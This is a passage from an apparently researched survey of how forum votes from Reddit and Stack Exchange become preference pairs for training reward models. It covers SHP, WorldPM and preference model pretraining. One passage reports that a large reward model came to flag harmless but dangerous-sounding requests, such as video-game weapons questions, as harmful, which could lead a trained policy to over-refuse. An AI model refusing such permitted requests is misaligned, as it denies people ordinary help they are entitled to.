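SHP has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, ranging from 62,888 pairs in askengineers to 3,041 in asksocialscience. The Stanford researchers chose communities with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value answers for being helpful. They also wanted answers with some objective basis, so they included askscience but not AskAmericans. Because Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, the researchers started from those and used the site's search to find up to 25 similar posts for each, collecting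 up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. SHP therefore leans towards popular questions.

### One thread under three rules

Alibaba's Qwen team used a third rule for the reward models in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They subtracted an answer's downvotes from its upvotes and counted acceptance as one extra upvote. Any two answers to the same question with different totals could form a pair.

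Suppose a question has four answers, posted in the order A, B, C, D. A has 12 votes and is the accepted answer, B has 30 votes, C has 3 and D has −1. The table shows the result of applying each rule to these answers, assuming the thread meets SHP's other conditions.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Pairs allowed (better answer first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Stack Exchange | 5 | 5 | 2 | −1 | AC, AD, BC, BD, CD |
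| WorldPM | 13 | 30 | 3 | −1 | BA, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD |
| SHP | 13 | 31 | 4 | 0 | BA |

Under Anthropic's rule, A's 12 votes give log₂(13), or 3.7, which rounds to 4, and being the accepted answer raises it to 5. B's 30 votes give log₂(31), or 4.95, which rounds to 5. Because the two answers tie, the rule excludes that pair, and Anthropic would sample one of the other five.

SHP adds 1 to each total because Reddit does. D then scores 0, below the minimum of 2. Among the remaining three answers, B over A is the only pair in which the later answer scored higher. SHP would drop A over C and B over C because A and B were posted before C and might have scored higher for that reason.

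So the two rules have no pair in common. All five of Anthropic's pairs favour the earlier answer, so a head start could in principle explain every one of them. SHP avoids this problem but gives up a lot of information. For example, it can't use the votes that put D below zero, which are probably the clearest judgment in the thread.

The rules also differ in how much weight they give the asker's opinion. Without acceptance, A would have needed 22 votes to reach a score of 5 under Anthropic's rule, so acceptance was worth 10 votes. In WorldPM, it is worth one. The asker is only one person, but knows what the question meant and may have tried the answer. Neither team reports testing whether its weight for acceptance was right.

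### From threads to datasets

A preference pair needs at least two answers with different vote totals, so most forum questions give none. Wang and colleagues found that most posts in their Stack Exchange data had only one reply, and that many replies had no votes. They collected as many posts, answers and votes as they could, which yielded about 15 million pairs.

Busy threads can produce too many pairs. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, so 4 answers give up to 6 pairs and 50 give up to 1,225. A few popular posts could then dominate the training data, and the same answer would appear in many pairs, which makes overfitting easy. Developers therefore limit the number of pairs. Anthropic took one per question. *StackExchange Paired*, a dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, includes at most 10 per question, which is the number that five differently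 rated answers produce.

Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* extends SHP to Stack Exchange and has 4.8 million pairs in 129 subject areas, with each site's data in a separate folder. It keeps the rule that the later answer must score higher, but its other conditions are looser for Stack Exchange, which has stricter moderation than Reddit. A Stack Exchange question needs a score of at least 5, and an answer can have any score except zero. *SHP-2* allows negative scores because its creators think a downvoted answer on Stack Exchange is more likely to be inaccurate than abusive, and therefore useful as a bad example. Under these rules, D in the thread above would pass the minimum score, but it would still not appear in any pair because it was posted last and scored lowest.

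Not every dataset uses a timing rule. *PrefPalette* (2025), which models the preferences of individual communities, labeled whichever comment had more upvotes as the preferred one. Its pairs come from 680 subreddits in 2022.

| Dataset | Source | Which answer wins | Limit | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Stack Exchange set | Stack Exchange | Higher rounded score | 1 pair per question | 5.8 million |
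| Anthropic's Reddit set | About 50 subreddits | More upvotes | 1 pair per post | 1.1 million |
| SHP | 18 subreddits | Later and higher | 50 comments per post | 385,563 |
| SHP-2 | Reddit and Stack Exchange | Later and higher | 50 comments per Reddit post | 4.8 million |
| StackExchange Paired | Stack Exchange | Higher rating | 10 pairs per question | 10–100 million |
| WorldPM | Stack Exchange | More net votes, acceptance counting as one | – | About 15 million |
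| PrefPalette | 680 subreddits | More upvotes | 10,000 pairs per subreddit | About 6.8 million |

All these rules reduce two vote totals to a winner and a loser. *VPO* (2024) keeps more of the information by using the two SHP scores to set a target probability that one comment is better than the other, so a narrow win counts as weaker evidence than a wide one. This resembles the graded scales that some paid annotators use, except that the strength of the preference comes from how many people voted rather than how strongly any of them felt.

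### Exposure and herding

SHP's timing rule deals with one source of error, the head start. Another is that voters can see how other people have voted. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik and colleagues randomly added votes to posts on a social news site. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single positive vote raised the final rating by 25%, because later voters followed the earlier one. It also describes the "Music Lab" experiments of 2006, in which small differences in the quality of songs became very large differences in downloads when people were shown how popular each song was.

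Checking when comments were posted does not correct for this. A comment that happens to get an upvote in its first minutes can overtake an equally good one posted an hour earlier. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that their labels may not match what readers would choose if they voted independently, without seeing the score.

Requiring a wide gap between the two totals gives some protection against the effect of a lucky start. A boost of 25% can't turn two equal comments into a pair where one has twice the score of the other. Anthropic's rounding also helps, because a 25% boost to an answer with many votes adds about 0.3 to the logarithm, which changes the rounded score about a third of the time. But 25% is an average, and some posts will have gained much more.

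Votes also affect who sees a post. From June to October 2022, Wachs and colleagues gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, and compared them with questions that received none. The experiment covered 22,856 questions. The upvotes raised a question's rank and visibility, and made it more likely that somebody would answer it. This suggests that early votes help determine which questions enter a preference dataset, since a question needs two answers to give a pair. The experiment didn't test votes on answers, so it doesn't show how much an extra vote inflates an answer's total.

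Reddit's own AI search may add to the advantage of comments that are already popular. It takes a question, retrieves comments from across the site and combines them into one answer with quotations. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions three times each, then compared the comments it used with those it left out, in threads containing 14.68 million comments. The search strongly favored prominent comments that replied directly to the post. It was also more likely to use formal, directive writing than accounts of personal experience. The audit did not measure whether the quoted comments later received more votes. If they did, later vote totals would partly reflect which comments the search had quoted.

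### Length, popularity and correctness

Longer answers tend to get more votes, though Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation on Stack Exchange. The correlation may be partly deserved, since a longer answer often took more effort, but reward models exaggerate it. To track how its models learned, the team split held-out pairs into those where the longer answer had won and those where the shorter one had. Very early in training, a model had learned that longer answers usually win but not much else, and it was right on 82% of the first group and only 57% of the second.

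With more training, accuracy kept rising on pairs where the shorter answer had won and held steady on the rest. The correlation between answer length and the models' predictions fell as the models and the dataset grew, but it stayed above the correlation between length and votes. Training on a small vote-derived dataset is therefore riskier than one would expect from its labels alone, because the model may still rely mostly on length when training ends.

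Votes measure approval, not correctness. The Stanford researchers warn that the preferred comment in SHP is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments include no sources for their claims. Comments from askhistorians are an exception, because its strict moderators expect citations. SHP is also unsuitable for teaching a model to avoid harm. Its makers chose well-moderated communities, so it has few of the abusive answers a model would need as bad examples.

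An example in SHP-2 shows how hard it can be to tell what voters were rewarding. On the Stack Exchange site for academics, a reviewer asked what to say if a paper's author asks who reviewed it. The first answer, which got 2 votes, said it was fine to tell the truth and mentioned a paper that had thanked its referee by name. About six hours later, another user told the story of the physicist H. P. Robertson, who refereed a paper by Einstein and, as far as anyone knows, never told him. That answer got 5 votes, so the dataset marks it as better. Voters may have agreed with Robertson's discretion or just enjoyed the story about Einstein.

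One way to test vote rankings is to show the same answers to people who did not vote on them. In *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) took 200 popular requests for advice on Reddit and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge which of two replies was more helpful. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They preferred the runner-up to the top-voted reply 41% of the time.

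The votes therefore matched the workers' choices only slightly more often than a coin toss would. This was a hard comparison, because the two most popular replies to a popular post are probably both good. The result does not show how often the workers would have disagreed with the votes when the difference was bigger, as it was between B and D in the thread above. Some of the disagreement may also come from the workers, who were judging somebody else's problem. Even so, a rule that turns every difference in votes into a confident label will include many pairs that other readers would have labeled the other way.

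### Who votes

Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and the SHP-2 team thinks the same is likely true of Stack Exchange. Voters are a subset of these users. They far outnumber the small groups of contractors behind some paid datasets, and they chose to read about the subject. But a vote total doesn't show how many voters were experts or how many had tried the advice.

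Communities also differ in what they like. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studied 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits covering games, science, questions and answers, advice and politics. It compared comments in the top 5% of their subreddit by score with comments from the bottom 70%. Features that went with high scores in one type of community often went with low scores in another. A program that ranked comments only by how free they were of toxic language did slightly worse than guessing at telling high-scoring comments from low-scoring ones.

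These differences matter when a developer combines many forums into one dataset, because the pairs usually don't record which community voted on them. If one community upvotes jokes and another downvotes them, the reward model is trained on contradictory labels, which it can reconcile only if it can infer the community from the text of the question.

### How well models can predict votes

Models can predict which comment voters preferred, so the votes are not mostly noise. The Stanford researchers found that a model trained on all of SHP picked the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time on posts it had not seen, with results for individual subreddits ranging from 65% to 80%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of its own contractors with a similar accuracy of 72.4%, though on very different data. A larger model helped only slightly. The researchers released two reward models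 trained on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the one with 3 billion parameters scored 72.8% on the test data, while the one with 780 million scored 72.0%.

These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are tiny by current standards. The votes are therefore at least as predictable as the models' accuracy suggests, and larger models may predict them better. People still use these small models. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* uses the 780-million-parameter one to judge how well other models perform on SHP. Because it disagrees with 28% of the votes, it can measure small improvements only roughly.

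Accuracy falls when the training and test communities have little in common. According to the Stanford card, a model trained on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars. Training on all the communities together largely avoids this. In the VASTU study, the best model trained separately for each community had an average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.74, and the same model trained on all 15 together scored 0.73. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random popular comment above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing. Including the community in the training data seems to matter most, and specialising in it adds only a small gain.

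#### Does a bigger gap in votes make a better label?

Pairs with a wide gap in score are easier to predict, as we would expect if more readers agreed about them. The Stanford researchers found that they also make better training data. On the cooking subreddit, they trained a model only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs from any post. It was more accurate than a model trained on more data when tested on pairs where the winner had up to 3.5 times the loser's score, and no less accurate on the others.

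Wang and colleagues concluded instead, from Stack Exchange data, that the size of the vote gap does not affect performance. They sorted pairs into four groups by the difference in votes (1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more) and trained a reward model on each. On RewardBench, the model trained on the narrowest gaps did worst, with 79.9% against 84% to 86% for the rest. On RM-Bench, a test that includes answers with subtle errors, the order was reversed, with accuracy falling from 75.2% for the narrowest group to 71.1% for the widest. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, all four models were within a point of one another.

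The two results are compatible because the teams measured different things. The Stanford researchers tested how well a model predicts more votes from the same subreddit, while Wang and colleagues tested it on preferences from elsewhere. They also defined the gap differently. Reddit adds 1 to each count, so a pair with 3 and 1 votes has scores of 4 and 2. The ratio of 2 passes Stanford's filter, but the difference of 2 puts the pair in Wang and colleagues' narrowest group. A pair with 100 and 111 votes fails Stanford's filter but falls in the widest group. A developer who wants to predict a forum's votes has good reason to filter by ratio, but the case for filtering is weak for a general reward model.

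#### Written criteria and learned preferences

Training a language model on a community's votes works better than prompting one to judge comments from a description of what the community values. In the VASTU study, the best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached an AUROC of 0.62 when given a description of the community and the comment being replied to. With the same information, a model of 4 billion parameters reached 0.71 after training on the community's votes. With the most basic prompts, the larger models missed more than 80% of the comments the community had rated highly. They overlooked inside references, casual humor and first-hand experience.

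Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently help. The newest of them, GPT-5-mini, was the weakest. All the prompted models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the gap may now be smaller. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, which makes the task harder for a model that judges by current tastes.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale, using 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts. The judgments include votes on Stack Overflow and on the Stack Exchange sites for mathematics and law, votes on Reddit stories and jokes, and decisions by editors, reviewers and prize juries. For each of 42 tasks, they built three predictors. The first used only checks that a program could run, such as the length of a text or whether code passes its tests. The second also used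 a language model to apply criteria written in words. The third learned directly from the texts and the judgments.

The third predictor beat the second in every field, even though the team used four methods to search for criteria and also estimated how much any criteria they had missed could add. The difference, which they call the articulability gap, ranged from 8% to 28% for software and from 8% to 26% for mathematics, where one might expect clear rules to decide. The gap was largest for community votes and smallest for the choices of editors and judges, and it tended to grow with the number of people involved.

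So a vote total may contain information that no set of instructions for annotators or AI judges would capture. It is less certain that this information is worth having. Spangher and colleagues tested for spurious signals, such as the time of day when someone posted, and found that the gaps remained. Their annotators associated the gaps with work that was novel, clearly written or surprising, qualities that a good answer might well have. But Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is shared human knowledge, because they reached that interpretation only by ruling out other explanations. Some of the gap could come from community habits that a developer would prefer a chatbot not to learn.

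### Licences and data deals

The two main sources differ in their legal position. Stack Exchange content is available under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA, as Ivison and colleagues note for the half-million samples they used. This licence allows anyone to copy and adapt the text, including commercially, if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. Labelling a dataset with the licence does not settle how those conditions apply to a model trained on the text.

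Reddit's users own what they write, and Reddit grants others only limited rights to it. The Stanford researchers had no agreement with Reddit when they scraped SHP, but relied on its API terms at the time, which allowed people to "copy and display" user content. By July 2023, when they last updated the licence notes for SHP-2, the terms specifically did not allow training a machine learning model without the rights holders' permission. The researchers noted that the legality of training on public data also varies by country. Anthropic had also scraped Reddit but did not release its pairs.

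Forum owners now sell data that researchers used to collect for free. Stack Overflow offers companies more than 58 million questions and answers for commercial use, and names OpenAI as a partner. It advertises that the data includes feedback signals from users and moderators, so votes are part of what it sells. Reddit signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had scraped the site without permission, which Anthropic disputed.

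Academic researchers can still get recent Reddit data. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan collected posts from August 2025 to July 2026 through Reddit's official interface for their audit of its AI search. But most public preference datasets are older. SHP stops at the end of 2022, and PrefPalette covers only 2022. An advantage of this older text is that people wrote nearly all of it before ChatGPT existed. An answer posted since then may have come from a chatbot, and readers cannot tell from its vote total.

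### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is the largest site in a network that is a major source of training text. Wachs and colleagues note that the network supplies about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used collection for pretraining language models. In the summer and autumn of 2022, users posted about 3,600 new questions a day on Stack Overflow alone.

Activity on Stack Overflow had been falling for years by then, and it fell faster after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Programmers who once posted a question can now ask a chatbot, which may have learned the answer from Stack Overflow. Wachs and colleagues wrote in 2026 that participation was still declining, but they cited 2024 research that found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities, where members have stronger social ties.

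Falling traffic mainly reduces the supply of new preference pairs. The millions of existing pairs remain usable, and a good explanation of recursion from 2012 is still good. But a question about a software library released this year yields a pair only if at least two people answer it and enough readers vote. With fewer visitors, fewer questions get enough answers and votes, so the number of new pairs may well shrink faster than the number of new questions.

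The randomized upvotes suggest that small signs of appreciation can make users slightly more likely to answer others' questions. Within four weeks, 18.4% of users who had received an upvote answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of those who had not. The effect was still present after twelve weeks, and a second upvote did not increase it. Much of the effect came from the extra visibility, which brought the user an answer and seems to have encouraged them to help others in turn.

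## Pretraining reward models on forum votes

Preference model pretraining (PMP) trains a reward model on millions of public comparisons derived from votes, then on a small set of annotators' comparisons for the target task. Few of the vote-derived pairs concern the tasks people give a chatbot, and annotators' pairs, which do fit those tasks, cost too much to collect by the million. Askell and colleagues proposed PMP in 2021, hoping that a reward model that had already learned from many people's choices would need fewer examples to learn a particular kind of choice.

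### The extra stage of training

A reward model normally starts as a pretrained language model with a new output that produces a score, and is then trained directly on the annotators' pairs. Preference model pretraining (PMP) trains it on public comparisons first. The team made one pass over these comparisons, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) a tenth of that used in language model pretraining. For the final fine-tuning, they lowered it to a hundredth of the language model pretraining rate.

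The public comparisons included the vote-derived pairs described earlier, 5.8 million from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia and involved no voting. Where Wikipedia editors had undone a change and noted that they suspected vandalism, the team paired the affected section with and without the change and labeled the restored version as better. A mixture of all three sources was about 70% Stack Exchange.

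They then fine-tuned the reward models on seven small targets: human-ranked summaries of Reddit posts, the HellaSwag test of everyday common sense, and five datasets about ethics. These have little in common with programming questions on Stack Exchange. The team left out AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people ask whether they behaved badly, because one of the ethics datasets draws on it. Seeing the same material twice could have accounted for some of the apparent transfer.

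With 500 target pairs, PMP on the mixture clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about 1 billion parameters. Smaller models did not seem to benefit. With 5,000 target pairs the large models still gained, but by less, as one would expect if the public data were substituting for target examples the model had not yet seen. Askell and colleagues plot these gains but do not give numbers. In many cases PMP also raised a model's final accuracy, in addition to speeding up learning.

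How well a model predicted votes was an imperfect guide to how much it gained from pretraining on them. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, predicted the public comparisons less well than the trend from smaller models implied, and the team could not explain why. It still transferred significantly better than the smaller models.

### Splitting one ranked pair into two

Suppose answer A has 15 votes and answer B has 3. The obvious training pair puts A above B. Askell and colleagues got better results by attaching a word to each answer and making two new pairs:

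| Should score higher | Should score lower |
|---|---|
| GOOD: A | BAD: A |
| BAD: B | GOOD: B |

The reward model now has to judge whether a label fits an answer. Both items in a pair contain the same text, which changes what the model can learn. In the original pair, the loss depends on the difference between the scores of two texts:

$$r(A) - r(B)$$

After splitting, it depends on these two differences:

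$$r(\text{GOOD}: A) - r(\text{BAD}: A) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(\text{BAD}: B) - r(\text{GOOD}: B)$$

If the model added 3 to every score involving answer A, the score difference would change in the original pair but not in the split pairs, because the 3 cancels. The split pairs can therefore teach a model what good answers look like without determining how it ranks the texts themselves.

Splitting the pairs raised accuracy after fine-tuning by an average of 5 percentage points with 500 target pairs and 2 points with 5,000, though results varied considerably between tasks. These figures compare two versions of PMP, rather than PMP with ordinary training.

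The result surprised some of the team because a reward model's scores amount to a ranking, so pretraining on rankings should suit it. Elsewhere in the paper, comparisons had also helped most on tasks with a scale of quality. Their explanation is that a model pretrained on rankings has to unlearn them when the target task orders things differently. For example, Stack Exchange voters might rank a long technical answer first, while someone judging summaries would rank it last.

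### The scrambled-symbols experiment

To test this explanation, the team replaced text with meaningless symbols. They put all 676 two-letter combinations of capital letters in a random order, which served as the true ranking. Each training item was one symbol repeated several times. If AC came before PQ in the ranking, a string of ACs counted as better than a string of PQs.

They then made four damaged copies of the ranking by swapping random symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. With five letters, a light scramble might turn A, B, C, D, E into A, B, C, E, D, and a heavy one might produce C, D, E, A, B. They made another dataset with only two labels, good for the top half of the true ranking and bad for the bottom half. They pretrained a separate model on each dataset, fine-tuned them all on the true ranking, and compared them with a model that had no such pretraining.

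Models pretrained on more scrambled rankings needed more examples of the true ranking afterwards. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. The good-or-bad labels worked about as well as the moderately scrambled ranking and better than the most scrambled one.

This supports the idea that a wrong ranking is hard to unlearn. It is weaker evidence for splitting forum pairs. The good-or-bad labels in the experiment came from the true ranking, so they were coarse but never contradicted the target, whereas the labels made by splitting forum pairs kept every conflict between the votes and the target task. A closer test would have split the scrambled rankings in the same way.

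### Adding text prediction

PMP with the comparison loss alone transferred poorly. It helped when there were very few target examples, but with more of them the model fell behind one that had skipped PMP. The team fixed this by also training the model to predict the text of the better item in each pair, as in ordinary language model training:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{comparison loss} + \text{text-prediction loss on the better item}$$

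They gave the two parts equal weight. To check whether text prediction accounted for the whole benefit, they also tried it by itself, and it did about as well as no PMP. Only the combination consistently reduced the number of target examples needed. They show this for models pretrained on Reddit and fine-tuned on summaries and HellaSwag, and they observed similar results with the other sources.

Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained with only the comparison loss learns shallow cues, such as the length of an answer or how often certain words appear. These cues predict votes but may be useless elsewhere. Training the model to predict the text as well would keep it attending to the content. Later work found that reward models rely heavily on length early in training on Stack Exchange votes, which makes this explanation plausible.

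Ending every text with the same marker, and having the model give its score there, also helped with or without PMP. One or two final words can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and without the marker the model has to predict whether more words will follow.

### When a model writes the worse answer

People had written both items in each of these pairs. The team also tried pairs in which a model wrote the worse item. They fine-tuned a model of about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better comments in their Reddit pairs, then replaced each worse comment with a reply from that model.

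PMP on these pairs transferred significantly better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to the summaries, but results on the ethics datasets were mixed. Askell and colleagues point out that models wrote all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries, but nothing in the ethics datasets. A reward model that had learned to tell human from machine writing would therefore have an advantage on the two tasks where transfer improved.

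The result also raises doubts about what the votes contribute. Votes had selected the better comments but no longer determined the contrast the reward model learned, and transfer was no worse. Some of the benefit of PMP may come from training the model to tell better text from worse, whatever the source of the labels.

This shortcut was safe in 2021, when a developer could assume that a popular human comment was better than one written by a 3-billion-parameter model. Current models write better answers than many forum members do, so the label would now often be wrong.

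### Anthropic's 2022 assistant

In their work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues used PMP for all their reward models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on the same mixture of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on the crowdworkers' comparisons in HH-RLHF. They made only one pass over the data at each stage to limit overfitting.

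Their main tests of the reward models vary the size of the model, the amount of crowdworker data and the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness, but all include PMP. The tests therefore do not show whether the assistant would have been noticeably worse without the forum votes, or how many extra crowdworker comparisons would have replaced them.

The tests show that fresh labels remained valuable after PMP. Across the roughly 140,000 comparisons from the first two rounds of collection, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about the same amount. If the reward models had already learned from forum votes most of what they could learn from the crowdworkers' labels, the gains should have shrunk early.

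In a side experiment, the team measured how much more probability their models gave to popular Stack Overflow answers than to unpopular ones. The gap was wider for models trained with RLHF than for a baseline model trained on code. But the reward models had seen Stack Exchange votes during PMP, so the policy may have learned some of this preference indirectly from voters rather than from the crowdworkers.

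### WorldPM: the method at a larger scale

Anthropic's experiments left open whether PMP keeps improving as the public dataset grows. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team studied this question in 2025 with WorldPM (World Preference Modeling), which uses reward models of up to 72 billion parameters.

To choose a source, they took 800,000 pairs each from Quora, Reddit and Stack Exchange and trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. The table shows how often, in percent of pairs, each resulting reward model picked the better answer. In the Arena column, the better answer is the one that visitors to Chatbot Arena chose, and in the next column it is the one that reference answers or tests show is right. "Filtered" means that they first removed pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes.

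| Training data | Arena choices | Checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 84.9 | 73.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

Stack Exchange was the best of the three unfiltered sources on every test. Reddit's votes were barely better than chance at predicting what Arena visitors would choose. The choice of forum therefore matters a great deal, even with the same number of pairs.

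The choice of subject hardly affected scores on general tests. Models trained only on votes about mathematics or only on Stack Overflow did about as well as one trained on the whole network. These tests mostly reward qualities that many communities share, such as being correct and answering the question. The result therefore does not conflict with Stanford's warning that a model trained on cooking questions does poorly on questions about cars, which concerned predicting another community's votes.

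#### What filtering can and cannot show

Filtering raised Quora's RewardBench score by 16 points. The filter kept only pairs on which the votes agreed with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, so every remaining label was the same as that model's own. This would have been true even if Quora users had voted at random. The reward model's labels therefore explain the gain more simply than the removal of bad votes does, and the filtered result mainly measures AI feedback on Quora answers.

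Wang and colleagues also trained models on the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter had rejected. These models picked the better answer in only 16% to 20% of RewardBench pairs, far below chance. This result also follows from the selection, because every rejected label is the opposite of the reward model's choice. The team concluded that filtering mostly trains a new model to copy the judgments of the reward model used as the filter, and they used unfiltered votes for the main experiment.

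Filtering the Stack Exchange data changed the scores by no more than 2 points, so a 7-billion-parameter model learned nearly as much from the votes as from labels that matched the large reward model's choices.

#### Which abilities improved with scale

For the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. They describe their approach as consistent with Anthropic's good-or-bad method, but the loss they give is the ordinary comparison between two answers, without added labels or text prediction. This is essentially the version that transferred poorly in 2021. The much larger dataset or the stronger starting models may have made the labels and text prediction unnecessary, but nobody varied these factors separately.

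All three models got steadily better at spotting flawed answers, such as those with a planted factual error or well-written ones that miss the question. The loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same proportion.

Only the largest model improved on all six tests of mathematics, programming, science questions and precise instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on one programming test and on following instructions, but got worse on harder tests of code and science. This fits the earlier finding that PMP did not help small models, although the size needed depends on the task.

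Training on more forum votes did not help any of the models predict subjective judgments, whether these came from Arena visitors, NVIDIA's trained annotators or GPT-4. The loss on these judgments soon stopped falling, and in some cases it rose.

Wang and colleagues blame this partly on style. Arena visitors and GPT-4 tend to reward length and formatting, which the models relied on less as training went on. When the team corrected for both, the 72-billion-parameter model overtook the smaller one, except on GPT-4's labels. But more training data still did not help. The correction made little difference on NVIDIA's labels, so a preference for long answers cannot explain the lack of progress there. The team suspects a deeper conflict between what forum voters and other judges want.

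WorldPM, which was trained on forum votes, was right in some of its disagreements with Arena visitors. One visitor asked for a proof or disproof of this statement: if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The visitor preferred an answer with a false proof to one with a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. WorldPM scored the counterexample at 0.76 and the false proof at −1.84. The team picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the visitors were wrong when they disagreed with the model.

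The large model recognised harmful requests well. Late in training, though, it became more likely to treat a harmless request as harmful if it sounded dangerous, as a question about weapons in a video game might. A policy trained with such a reward model might learn to refuse too often.

### How many labels the votes save

In a more practical test, Wang and colleagues checked whether starting from WorldPM, rather than the ordinary language model, improves a reward model fine-tuned on purpose-made pairs. They used three datasets: HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs from NVIDIA's annotators; UltraFeedback, with about 100,000 based on GPT-4's ratings; and a collection of about 800,000 from the RLHFlow project.

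The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy, corrected for style. The column for checkable answers averages the eight tests the team classed as objective.

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Arena choices, without → with WorldPM | Checkable answers, without → with | Harmlessness (RMB), without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8 → 66.7 | 69.7 → 74.9 | 69.4 → 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 72.2 → 75.5 | 69.6 → 68.4 |
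| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1 → 68.9 | 78.1 → 79.0 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

On the checkable tests, WorldPM raised scores by 5.2 points with the smallest dataset, 3.3 with the middle one and less than 1 with the largest. In 2021, Anthropic had also found larger gains with 500 pairs than with 5,000 within its own target datasets. Model size matters too, since the 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.6 points on HelpSteer2, half as much as the large one. The paper reports its headline gains as relative percentages, which makes them look bigger. The largest, 14% on a coding test, is a rise from 60.8 to 69.3.

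The table also gives a rough idea of how many labels the votes can replace. On checkable answers, 7,000 pairs with WorldPM produced a better model than 100,000 pairs without it, but a worse one than 800,000 pairs without it. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in quality as well as size, and NVIDIA's careful annotations may help more per pair than GPT-4's ratings. Fine-tuning on growing portions of one dataset, as Askell and colleagues did, would give a better estimate.

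Votes can replace a small labeled dataset on some tests. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs predicted 62.8% of Arena choices. Without a correction for style, models of the same size predicted 62.1% when trained only on HelpSteer2 and 60.9% when trained only on UltraFeedback. The one trained on RLHFlow's 800,000 pairs did clearly better, at 65.5%, so with equal numbers of pairs, purpose-made labels worked better than votes.

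Fine-tuning on annotators' pairs brought WorldPM closer to what people asked for but also made it worse at detecting mistakes. Before fine-tuning, it was right about 90% of the time on two of the tests for flawed answers. Afterward, the 72-billion-parameter model scored between 79% and 85% on one of them, which tests for planted factual errors.

Forum votes can therefore reduce the number of labels needed from annotators, but they are a poor substitute for having any. They save the most labels for a developer with a large model and a few thousand labeled pairs, and almost none for one who already has hundreds of thousands.

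#### The effect on a trained policy

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the better reward model led to a better policy. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models, only one of which started from WorldPM, on Qwen's internal preference data. They then used each one to train the reasoning model QwQ-32B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

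| Internal test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| Following instructions | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |

On public tests the gains were smaller, from 91.1 to 93.1 on Arena Hard and from 90.9 to 91.0 on AlpacaEval. These results are the paper's strongest evidence for PMP because they test the answers a policy writes, not just a reward model's choices. However, AI judges scored the answers, and the paper does not report how much internal preference data the reward models had, so the results do not show how many labels WorldPM saved.

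The votes helped most with answers that programs can often check, but developers now need reward models mainly for other kinds of answers. For those, Wang and colleagues expect better annotation to bring more progress than additional pretraining. The gain in creative writing suggests that they may be slightly too pessimistic about votes.

### Later work on cheap comparisons

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), published two months after WorldPM, lists the version of WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback among its baselines and calls it state of the art.

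More comparisons do not automatically make a better reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained one reward model on each of almost all the popular preference datasets on Hugging Face, plus one on the whole collection. None beat a model trained on the paper's own mixture, which people and AI models had curated together. This is consistent with WorldPM, where training on Stack Exchange data worked better than training on the same number of pairs from Reddit or Quora.

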